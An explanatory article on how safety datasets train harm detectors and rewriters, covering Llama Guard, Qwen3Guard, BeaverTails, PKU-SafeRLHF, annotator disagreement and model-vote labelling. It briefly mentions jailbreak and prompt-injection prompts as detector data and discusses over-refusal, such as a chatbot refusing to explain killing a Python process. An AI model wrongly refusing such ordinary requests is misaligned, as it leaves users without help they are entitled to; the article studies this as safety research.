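# How safety datasets train language models to detect and rewrite harmful text, and what they can guarantee

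## Harm detectors, rewriters and the datasets behind them

A safety dataset is a collection of texts labeled as harmful or acceptable, sometimes with acceptable rewrites of the harmful ones. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these datasets to train two kinds of tool. A harm detector, which research papers also call a guard model, guardrail or safety classifier, labels text as harmful or not and usually names the kind of harm. A rewriter, also called a detoxifier, turns harmful text into acceptable text and keeps as much of the meaning as it can. Both tools depend on a policy, the written rules for what counts as harmful, and a taxonomy, the policy's list of harm categories, such as violence, fraud and self-harm. Policies vary between products, so an insult that breaks the rules of a homework helper may be acceptable in a tool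 for novelists.

Many current detectors are themselves language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, built at Meta. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and it follows "unsafe" with a line listing the codes of the violated categories. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" in the first position also serves as a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts.

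Llama Guard is now a historical system, but later detectors have extended its idea of including a policy in the input. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a detector that takes a complete written policy from the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company developed this approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI can now change its policies without training a new model. Other work changes what the detector computes. Detectors usually estimate p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a text x. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) instead compares p(x | y), the probability of the text given each label, using a language model that fills in blanked-out words.

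Unlike a detector, a rewriter needs training data made of parallel pairs, each containing a harmful text and its acceptable rewrite. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to write neutral versions of rude sentences. In one pair, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes the same question about "this person". A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to turn rude text into neutral text, much as a translation program learns from sentences in two languages. Sometimes the insult is the whole message, as in "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", and no rewrite can remove it and keep the sense. *ParaDetox* leaves out those sentences, so a rewriter trained on it has no examples of the hardest cases.

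### Where the two tools act

Detectors are most visibly used on live conversations. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of detectors from Alibaba's Qwen team, including a version that checks both the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer. The prompt goes to the chatbot and the detector at the same time, and the surrounding software uses the detector's label to decide whether to break off the conversation. If the conversation continues, the detector checks each token (a word or a piece of one) of the answer as the chatbot writes it. This makes it possible to stop an answer partway, which a detector that waits for the finished answer cannot do.

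Commercial services place their checks at the same points. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs classifiers on its own servers that can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents offers checks on inputs, outputs and the agent's calls to outside tools, but developers must supply the rules. A rewriter can also work on the answer. The project page *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data* describes a chatbot whose rude reply is rewritten so that the user receives only the neutral version.

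Developers also use detectors and rewriters on the text they train models on. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 with two detectors and kept the higher score, because they preferred a false alarm to a missed page. Instead of discarding harmful pages, they had a language model rewrite them with explanation and context. One example was a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The model turned it into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it grew out of racism. The rewrite was meant to preserve the facts, but the excerpt printed in the paper omits the city and the year and adds trees that the original page does not mention.

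Detectors built for training text and detectors built for chat classify different text as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran four training-text filters and three chat detectors over the same sentences. All four filters passed 257,210 of the sentences, but each chat detector marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of those as unsafe, roughly 1.5% to 4%. The filters did not detect harms involving intellectual property, privacy or political speech, the categories that the chat detectors flag most. Among the chat detectors, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge agreed substantially, but Llama Guard's classifications differed from both.

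### What a record contains

The basic unit of a safety dataset is the record. This invented one has every field that matters for the two tools.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write something nasty to my flatmate, who never washes up. |
| Answer | You lazy pig. Everyone in this flat is sick of your dishes in the sink. Wash them. |
| Harm label, prompt | Harmful |
| Harm label, answer | Harmful |
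| Category | Harassment |
| Refusal label | No (the model did as the user asked) |
| Safe rewrite | Everyone in this flat is tired of finding your dishes in the sink. Please wash them. |

The rewrite keeps the complaint and drops the insult. If the model had declined to write the message, the prompt would still be labeled "harmful", but the refusal label would be "yes" and the answer would be harmless, so there would be nothing to rewrite.

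Published datasets usually fill only some of these rows. Inan and colleagues had in-house experts label each of their 13,997 examples for whether the prompt was safe, whether the answer was safe, and the category of each. WildGuardMix, from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), has about 92,000 examples in 13 categories, with labels for harm in the prompt, harm in the answer, and refusal. Most detection datasets contain no rewrites, as *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) points out, so rewriters need separate datasets.

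Records in these datasets often have blank fields. More than half of the items in WildGuardMix's training portion are prompts without an answer. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1,112 of the 1,964 test records in Aegis 2.0, another dataset for detectors, have a label only for the prompt. A dataset may therefore have far fewer examples for judging answers than its total record count suggests.

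### The basic scores

To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled items that it did not train on and count four outcomes. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless items:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

All the usual scores come from these counts.

| Score | Definition | Here |
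|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the detector flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | about 71% |
| Missed-harm rate | Share of harmful items that get through; one minus recall | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless items that the detector flags | 45 / 900 = 5% |

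Plain accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, is 93.5% in this example, but a detector that never flags anything would reach 90%. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores the 855 harmless items that the detector correctly let through. However, a single F1 score doesn't show whether a detector misses a lot of harm or flags a lot of harmless text, and these problems need different fixes. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless text, while raising it does the reverse.

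### From comments to conversations

The first large datasets of this kind came from people arguing online. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, of the Wikimedia Foundation and Google's Jigsaw unit, gathered 63 million comments from Wikipedia's article and user discussion pages. They paid online workers to judge whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Because people often disagree, about ten workers judged each comment. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few to train on, so the team added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

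Wulczyn and colleagues' detector, which used short strings of characters rather than whole words, performed as well as the pooled judgment of three crowdworkers. They set its threshold so that it missed as many attacks as it raised false alarms, which made precision and recall both 63%. It flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, but attacks were so rare that more than a third of the comments it flagged were harmless.

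Google released Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity, in 2017. By 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, a trade news site. Google's Jigsaw unit also supplied data for public competitions. Each record in its Wikipedia comment challenge is a comment with six yes-or-no labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The Hugging Face dataset card, *JigsawToxicityPred*, lists 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing. Civil Comments followed, with around 2 million comments from news sites between 2015 and 2017. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) used a subset of 448,000 with labels for toxicity and for mentions of personal identity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues,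 2019), by Jigsaw researchers, used similar identity labels to check whether detectors perform worse on comments about particular groups.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw's data remain in other datasets. Logacheva and colleagues took a third of their candidate sentences from Jigsaw's comments, and Locus Lab's *safety_data*, a collection from the group behind *Safety Pretraining*, still includes a Jigsaw file alongside newer web text.

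A detector trained on comments can miss most toxic chatbot prompts. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts from a public chatbot demo in the spring of 2023 and labelled about 7% of them toxic. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts (its recall), although 90.9% of the prompts it flagged were toxic (its precision). The threshold was part of the problem, since in a trial a cut-off of about 0.04 would have missed only one toxic prompt in 48. But no threshold separated toxic from harmless prompts well.

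The training data mattered too. Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on chatbot prompts from ToxicChat. Training on Jigsaw comments gave an F1 of 28.4%, and training on ToxicChat prompts gave 72.1%. The version trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5% of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules), compared with 4.7% for the version trained on Jigsaw. The comparison somewhat favors ToxicChat, since its training and test prompts came from the same demo in the same two weeks. Even so, training on a mixture of six older datasets gave an F1 of only 42.7%. People who post comments state their views outright, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, often in polite language.

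Datasets for chatbots multiplied from that year on. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues counted 144 open datasets on language-model safety up to December 2024, including nine from 2020 or earlier, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024. Most of these are used only to test models, but the ones built for detectors changed what a label applies to.

A comment has one author, but a chatbot exchange has two parties with different roles, and either party's messages may be harmful. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is unsafe. A detector for comments cannot make that distinction, so *Llama Guard* treats judging the user's messages and judging the chatbot's as separate tasks.

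In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead gave the question and answer a single label. A pair counts as harmless if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, so a harmful question with a safe answer can be labelled harmless. In the flatmate example, the prompt asked for something nasty, but the pair could have passed if the chatbot had written a polite request instead. Ji, Liu and colleagues reasoned that blocking every suspicious prompt leaves users without help that the chatbot could safely give. However, the label doesn't rate the prompt alone, so a detector trained on it has to wait for an answer.

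Comment datasets had no equivalent of a chatbot's refusal. Rao and colleagues illustrate the need for a separate refusal label with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Explaining the command and refusing to discuss violence are both harmless answers, but the refusal is a mistake. The researchers tested whether a harm label could replace a refusal label by counting every "safe" answer as a refusal. With harm labels from Llama Guard 2, this method scored an F1 of 64.1% at detecting refusals, compared with 98.1% for GPT-4 when they asked it about refusal directly.

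The datasets of 2023 and 2024 have stayed in use longer than many of the detectors that their makers trained on them. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a new detector trained on WildGuardMix's training portion and tests it on BeaverTails, among other datasets. The datasets' fields have also become the standard output of newer tools. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), the version of Qwen3Guard that assesses finished text gives a chatbot's answer a harm category, a refusal label and a safety label of "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial".

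## Who decides what counts as harmful, and how examples are labelled

The people who build a safety dataset usually decide what counts as harmful in it. They write the policy, divide it into categories and draft instructions for the annotators, who may be people or language models, to follow when labelling texts. No policy covers every text, so annotators also make many small decisions.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset with unusually detailed annotation instructions, built by a team led by Peking University. The team settled on 19 harm categories after several rounds of discussion with its annotators and gave each a short definition. "Drugs", for instance, covers the illegal production, transport, sale or consumption of drugs. An annotator reads a prompt with its answer and decides whether the pair is safe. If it is unsafe, the annotator marks the categories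 that apply and then a severity level.

In one example from the annotators' manual, a pupil asks how to punish a classmate with force. One answer suggests luring the classmate into an alley and beating him with an iron rod. This question-answer pair is labelled unsafe, under the categories violence and physical harm. Another answer declines and recommends a friendly talk, so that pair is labelled safe and gets no category.

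Categories often overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always occur together. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found that annotators often marked the same pair as both "violence" and "non-violent unethical behavior", because the violence category also covers incitement and help with crimes that need no physical force. The PKU-SafeRLHF manual lets annotators leave out a category if its harm is much smaller than the others in the same pair, so a missing label doesn't always mean the harm is absent.

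### Severity levels

A yes-or-no label puts a rude remark and a plan for a massacre in the same class. PKU-SafeRLHF separates them with three levels of severity, based partly on film and video-game ratings, emergency management and Anthropic's rules for dangerous AI capabilities.

| Level | Harm | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort to a person or limited social impact; no law broken | Simple personal measures |
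| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death; possibly illegal | Government or a professional agency |
| Severe | Mass casualties or large economic or environmental damage to groups | National or international resources |

Of the unsafe pairs, 72.5% are labelled moderate, and the rest are split about evenly between minor and severe. The levels are hard to apply consistently, even for the people who wrote them. The manual rates the advice to beat a classmate with an iron rod as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. But the general definition of minor harm excludes anything illegal, and beating someone with an iron rod is a crime almost everywhere.

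Detectors also have trouble with the severity levels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that a detector trained on its labels reached an F1 of 93% for telling safe pairs from unsafe ones, but 49% for minor harm, 81% for moderate and 67% for severe. The detector recognized fewer than half of the minor cases. Minor cases are scarce in the data, which probably explains some of the gap, but unclear boundaries between the levels would have the same effect.

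### Political judgments in a taxonomy

Some categories depend on where the policy's writers live. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the category "endangering national security" includes "splitting the country" and lists organizing for a region's independence as an example of severe harm. Campaigning for independence is ordinary politics in Scotland or Quebec. The category's examples of minor harm include discussing "private reactionary topics".

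Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category called "politically sensitive topics", defined fairly narrowly as deliberately spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes an in-house test of 1,412 prompts on such topics, of which 862 count as harmful. The largest Qwen3Guard model reached an F1 of 88.6% in its stricter setting, compared with 48.3% for the best detector from another developer and 19.8% for Llama Guard 3. Since Alibaba's team wrote both the policy and the test, these scores mostly measure agreement with Alibaba's policy, which the other detectors were not trained on.

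### What the annotator judges

Two datasets with the same categories can give the same record opposite labels if their annotators judge different units. PKU-SafeRLHF follows the BeaverTails rule of one label per prompt-answer pair, so a pair with a harmful prompt and a safe answer counts as safe. WildGuardMix has separate labels for prompts and answers, so the same prompt would still be labelled harmful.

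One prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF comes from a user whose company faces a government lawsuit and who wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The first answer explains how to pay through an intermediary, and that prompt-answer pair is labelled unsafe. The second warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer, and that pair is labelled safe. This causes no problem for a detector that reads whole pairs, but a prompt detector trained on the same labels without the answers would get contradictory examples. BeaverTails carries the same risk because its larger version has 99,734 distinct pairs but only 16,851 distinct prompts, or about six answers per prompt.

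The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that labels in existing datasets differ more for prompts than for answers. It suggests that the makers of these datasets had different ideas about where to stop harm. Some let a borderline prompt through and rely on the chatbot to answer it safely, which the report calls "trust-but-verify". Others want to block the prompt before the chatbot sees it, even if the answer would have been harmless. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the labelling rules of BeaverTails and WildGuardMix.

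### How often annotators disagree

For the larger version of BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues collected an average of 3.34 judgments per pair from a team of more than 70 crowdworkers. The workers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe. In the smaller version, only one worker labelled each pair, so it has no agreement rate.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe" and 45% "safe". If two workers assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree about half the time:

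0.5536² + 0.4464² ≈ 0.506

A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the observed agreement gets from chance towards perfection. If the published rate refers to pairs of workers, kappa is about

(0.817 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.63

For comparison, in *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three annotators used a written policy from the industry consortium MLCommons to judge chatbot answers produced by known attack methods. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.786. The shared policy may have helped them agree, although answers to deliberate attacks may also be easier to judge.

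The BeaverTails workers agreed much less about degrees of harm. When they ranked two answers to the same question by harmlessness, they agreed 60.91% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed.

PKU-SafeRLHF showed annotators a suggested label from GPT-4, along with its reasoning, to make their labels more consistent. Agreement among GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality checkers, project managers and researchers then ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. These figures are slightly higher than the one for BeaverTails, but the judgments were less independent, because people who see the same suggestion may agree simply by accepting it. The project also sent back batches that failed its checks. GPT-4 inspected a fifth of each batch and had to approve at least 80% of the labels it inspected. Human checkers and researchers then took smaller samples and required at least 85% approval, so a batch could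 pass with up to 15% of those sampled labels in dispute.

Different language models also give conflicting labels. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models, two from OpenAI and three from Alibaba, label answers from the drugs and weapons portion of BeaverTails. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items, even when both came from the same company. The researchers estimated that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. They extrapolated from one category and from models that are now old, but the models' disagreement rate is close to the 18% among BeaverTails' own workers.

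A third kind of evidence comes from relabelling. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), who work for FutureAGI, a company that builds detectors, started with a collection of public datasets and private company data that covered toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text written to hijack a model's instructions). They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro review each label and explain its decision, and they checked samples of the results by hand. Gemini changed 20.90% of the 48,218 text labels, 9,738 from "failed" (harmful) to "passed" and only 341 in the other direction.

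The lopsided result suggests that many of the original labels were based on alarming words, regardless of context, and Avinash and colleagues explain it the same way. But the study can't establish how many labels were wrong, because Gemini may have applied a more lenient policy than the original annotators and nobody relabelled the whole set independently. Avinash and colleagues accepted Gemini's changes to text labels in both directions, but for images they kept every original "failed" label, although Gemini had disagreed with 2,104 of them.

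### Why annotators disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement between annotators: mistakes in doing the task, unclear wording in the policy, and differences in values. The disagreement rate alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often explain their decisions inaccurately afterwards, so the researchers instead inferred each annotator's unwritten rules from the labels.

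The researchers first listed concepts that might matter for safety, such as a mention of ammunition or a chatbot that changes the subject, and recorded which ones each text contained. For each annotator, they then fitted a short set of rules that predict "unsafe" when certain concepts occur together. Comparing two sets of rules shows where two annotators differ. To test the method, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the rules relied on drug concepts for the first copy and weapon concepts for the second. For the five ordinary models, the rules correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the BeaverTails decisions, so they describe an annotator's habits only roughly.

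The team then applied the method to DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations with a chatbot. A group of 123 people rated every conversation, and safety experts supplied a reference label. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some marked conversations as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. These raters misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions could prevent this mistake.

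Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without contradicting a harmful statement, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had marked these responses as safe, but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject is enough, so the raters' objections were reasonable.

Raters' judgments sometimes differed by age or education. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education marked this as unsafe, possibly because they took it for medical advice, while those with a high school education or less marked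 it as safe. Each example is a single conversation, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education causes the difference. They also warn against predicting a person's judgments from their demographic group.

Dialect also affects labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that features of African American English were associated with higher toxicity ratings in widely used datasets of tweets. Detectors trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive. Annotators were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in. The annotators had been misreading the tweets, and adding votes from people who misread them in the same way would not have corrected the labels.

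BeaverTails acknowledges a related weakness. Its crowdworkers all had a college-level education and similar cultural backgrounds. A high agreement rate among them may partly reflect what they have in common.

### Labelling by model vote

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly label examples by a vote among several language models. Qwen3Guard's training set contains more than 1.19 million examples, a mix of human-labelled and synthetic data. Alibaba's team had several versions of its own Qwen models label the unlabelled items and combined their answers by vote, using a small set of human labels as a reference. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the resulting safety labels had an F1 above 90% on human-labelled validation data.

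Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three models each get a yes-or-no label wrong 10% of the time, independently. All three will be right on 72.9% of the items and all three wrong on 0.1%, so a unanimous label is wrong about once in 730 cases. If the three always make the same mistakes, every vote is unanimous and 10% of the labels are still wrong. Models from one company have similar training, and the overlap in their errors is probably between these extremes.

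GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations, uses voters from different companies. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built it from portions of nine datasets, including BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0. The datasets had incompatible taxonomies, and some had no categories. The team first matched equivalent categories, such as "violence and physical harm" in WildGuardMix and "violence, aiding and abetting" in BeaverTails, leaving 19. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15.

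The team relabelled every conversation, because translating the old labels into the new categories would have carried over their errors and mismatches. Small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged each conversation. If all three agreed on whether it was safe and on exactly which categories it violated, their label became final, as happened for 20,133 conversations. The other 12,327, or 38%, went to human annotators, who could refer to the category definitions and standard examples.

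A conversation went to a person whenever the three models disagreed about any category, and more than a third of GuardZoo's unsafe examples belong to several. The models may therefore have disagreed about whether a conversation was safe in fewer than 38% of cases. Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as "human-annotated", but they also report that the models alone settled 62% of the labels. If all three models make the same mistake, the error is in that 62%, which no person was assigned to check.

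Existing detectors did poorly with the merged categories. Without further training, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 80.23% for spotting unsafe conversations in GuardZoo, but only 26.63% for naming the category, averaged over the 15 categories. Training on GuardZoo raised the two scores to 91.26% and 70.54%. Much of the initial gap between the scores therefore came from definitions that a detector can learn.

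A common taxonomy did not make the source datasets interchangeable. Mo and colleagues kept all the ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation conversations out of training, then tested the trained detectors on them. The same Qwen3Guard model's F1 for unsafe conversations fell to 36.94% on this test, even though the conversations had been relabelled in the same way.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Voting gives an example one label even when the voters disagree. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies. Few examples in the training data had this label, so the Qwen team added more by finding items on which two differently trained models disagreed.

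The team divided the training data into two halves, A and B. On half A it trained two models, one with a larger share of safe examples and one with a larger share of unsafe examples. Both models then labelled half B. Each item received the label both models gave it, or "controversial" if they disagreed. The team then trained two models on B in the same way and used them to label A. Splitting the data this way keeps a model from labelling examples that it may have memorized.

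The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself about which mix of safe and unsafe examples makes a model stricter. In a preliminary experiment, doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive, moving some borderline items from unsafe to safe. But in the description of the procedure, the model with extra safe examples is called "Strict" and tends to predict "unsafe".

Probability theory supports the experiment. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text x is unsafe are

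P(unsafe | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe)] × [P(unsafe) / P(safe)]

The last factor is the ratio of unsafe to safe examples in the training data. Suppose a borderline text is 1.5 times as likely to occur among unsafe examples as among safe ones. With equal numbers of each, its odds of being unsafe are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the number of safe examples doubles, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%, and a detector with a 50% threshold classifies the text as safe. The report's description most likely swaps the two mixes. This error would not affect the final labels, because a conflict counts as "controversial" whichever model is the strict one.

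More importantly, an item can be labelled controversial without any people disagreeing about it. The procedure finds items whose label changes with the training mix, which are the ones near the models' own boundary between safe and unsafe. People will disagree about some of these items, but others may just be badly written or unusual. Conversely, if two cultures disagree about a topic but the original labels reflect only one view, both models will probably learn that view and mark the topic as clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

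### Strict and loose scores

Users of Qwen3Guard can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives the F1 scores of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, on seven sets of English test prompts.

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
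| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Switching the same model from strict to loose mode raises its score by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15.4 on Aegis. The Qwen team concludes that the benchmarks follow different policies, with borderline prompts often labelled harmful in Aegis and harmless in ToxicChat.

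Policy may not be the whole explanation, because only 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, and false alarms lower F1 more when harm is rare. A detector that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% if half the prompts are harmful, but only 58% if 7% are. A stricter mode, which flags more, would therefore tend to do worse on ToxicChat even if every dataset followed the same policy.

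The headline average for this model is 90.0, higher than either average in the table, because the Qwen team used the better of the two modes' scores for each test set, as a note under the results explains. The other detectors had only one set of scores. One of them, PolyGuard, averaged 87.0, which is three points below Qwen3Guard in the published comparison, but it would be slightly ahead if Qwen3Guard had to use one mode throughout. The higher scores are a fair guide to what an operator might get if they know which policy applies and can choose a mode in advance, but not if they have to guess.

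### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

Most datasets give each item one final label, usually decided by majority vote. A single label is useful because a detector has to either let a message through or stop it, and a test needs a correct answer to compare with the detector's. Some disagreement is also plain error, like that of the DICES raters who judged the user's message, and keeping it would teach the detector to repeat the mistake. After a larger model corrected the Qwen team's labels, a mid-sized Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts rose slightly, by an average of about half a point in strict mode and one point in loose mode.

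There is also a principled argument for giving each example a single label. A company's policy is a decision about its own product, and its annotators' job is to apply that decision, whatever they think of it. On this view, frequent disagreement among annotators means the policy needs better wording.

Oesterling and colleagues object that majority voting treats all disagreement as error. If a phrase in the policy is unclear, a vote decides the label for each item but doesn't clarify the phrase, so the next group of annotators may label the same items differently. Annotators who recognize a harm that most others miss can also be outvoted. Better wording doesn't always avoid the problem, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. For example, someone clarifying a ban on "offensive language" has to decide whether a history teacher may quote a slur.

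Qwen3Guard provides some evidence on whether it helps to label borderline cases separately. The team trained its mid-sized model with and without the "controversial" label. The model averaged 85.8 on the seven prompt sets without the label, compared with 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode with it, so the label did not improve the average for an operator who always used the same mode. But on ToxicChat, loose mode scored 80.9 against 71.1 for the model without the label, and on Aegis, strict mode scored 90.9 against 86.1. The label is therefore useful to an operator who knows which policy to apply and can choose the mode that fits it.

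How developers can handle disagreement depends on its cause. They can correct mistakes about the task and rewrite unclear rules. When people disagree because their values differ, developers still have to pick a label for the detector to act on, but they can keep the individual judgments beside it. This takes little extra work once people have made the judgments, and it lets a later user with a different policy choose a different label. Collecting enough judgments per item is expensive. Matching the 123 ratings for each DICES conversation would require about 12 million ratings for the distinct pairs in BeaverTails.

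Another option is to leave the policy out of the labels and have a model read it each time it judges a text. *CourtGuard* searches a set of policy documents for the passages most relevant to a chatbot's answer. One language model argues from those passages that the answer is harmful, and another argues that it is acceptable. After two rounds, a third scores the answer from 1 to 3 on each of two measures, breach of policy and practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe. To change the policy, the operator replaces the documents. Suleymanov and colleagues swapped in rules about vandalism on Wikipedia, and the system classified 90% of 100 edits correctly without new training. Half of the edits were vandalism, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

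The same system matched 89% to 91% of the labels in a sample of 180 items from PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on the language model it ran on, but only 63% to 75% in a sample of the same size from BeaverTails. The large gap is surprising because the two datasets come from the same research group and have nearly the same rule for judging a pair. Suleymanov and colleagues also use their system to look for labelling errors in existing datasets, and BeaverTails may well contain more errors than PKU-SafeRLHF. But the system was judging by other organizations' policies, so in some of its disagreements with BeaverTails, both labels may be correct under their own rules.

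## How examples for harm detectors are collected and generated

Developers have to find or write harmful texts before annotators can label them, and such texts are rare in ordinary use. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation system. In a sample of prompts from the company's users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. An annotator reading prompts at random would read nearly 6,000, on average, for each hateful threat.

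Developers can search real conversations for harmful examples, pay people to attack a chatbot, or have language models write examples. Most large datasets mix these sources. In WildGuardMix, for example, most of the text is synthetic.

### Searching real conversations

ToxicChat is a dataset of prompts from a public chatbot demo. Lin and colleagues labelled the prompts themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, because users' messages might contain personal information. In an initial trial, four researchers labelled 720 prompts and agreed on 96% of them, but toxic prompts were so rare that they would have agreed on about 87% by chance.

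To reduce the number of prompts people had to read, the team used Perspective API to filter out those with very low toxicity scores and counted them as harmless. In a first batch of 7,599 prompts, this removed 4,668 and left 2,931 for people to read. In a trial, the filter missed one of 48 toxic prompts, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 11%. The finished dataset has about 720 toxic prompts.

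OpenAI used a more elaborate method called active learning, in which the current detector helps choose the texts that people label next. Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of production traffic (text from live use), masked personal details and scored every item with their latest detector. They selected some items at random to keep the training data close to actual use. They selected others because their high scores meant they were probably harmful, and the rest because their scores were near 0.5, where the detector was least certain and a label would improve it most. After annotators labelled the selection, the team retrained the detector and repeated the process.

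The researchers compared active learning with random selection. Both versions began with the same 6,000 public examples and went through three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 items from 500,000. About 40% of the items chosen by active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Self-harm examples made up 1.85% of the active-learning selections and 0.09% of the random ones, or about 37 versus two in every 2,000 labels. Detectors trained on the active-learning selections also improved more in every category.

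With this method, a detector can only pick out kinds of harm it already partly recognizes. If it scores a new kind of harm near zero, annotators will see examples of it only through the random part of the selection, at their very low natural rate.

Real conversations are also hard to get and share. OpenAI did not publish its production test data, for privacy and legal reasons. Lin and colleagues would have preferred prompts from busier services such as ChatGPT, but only the companies that run those services have that data.

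### Paying people to attack

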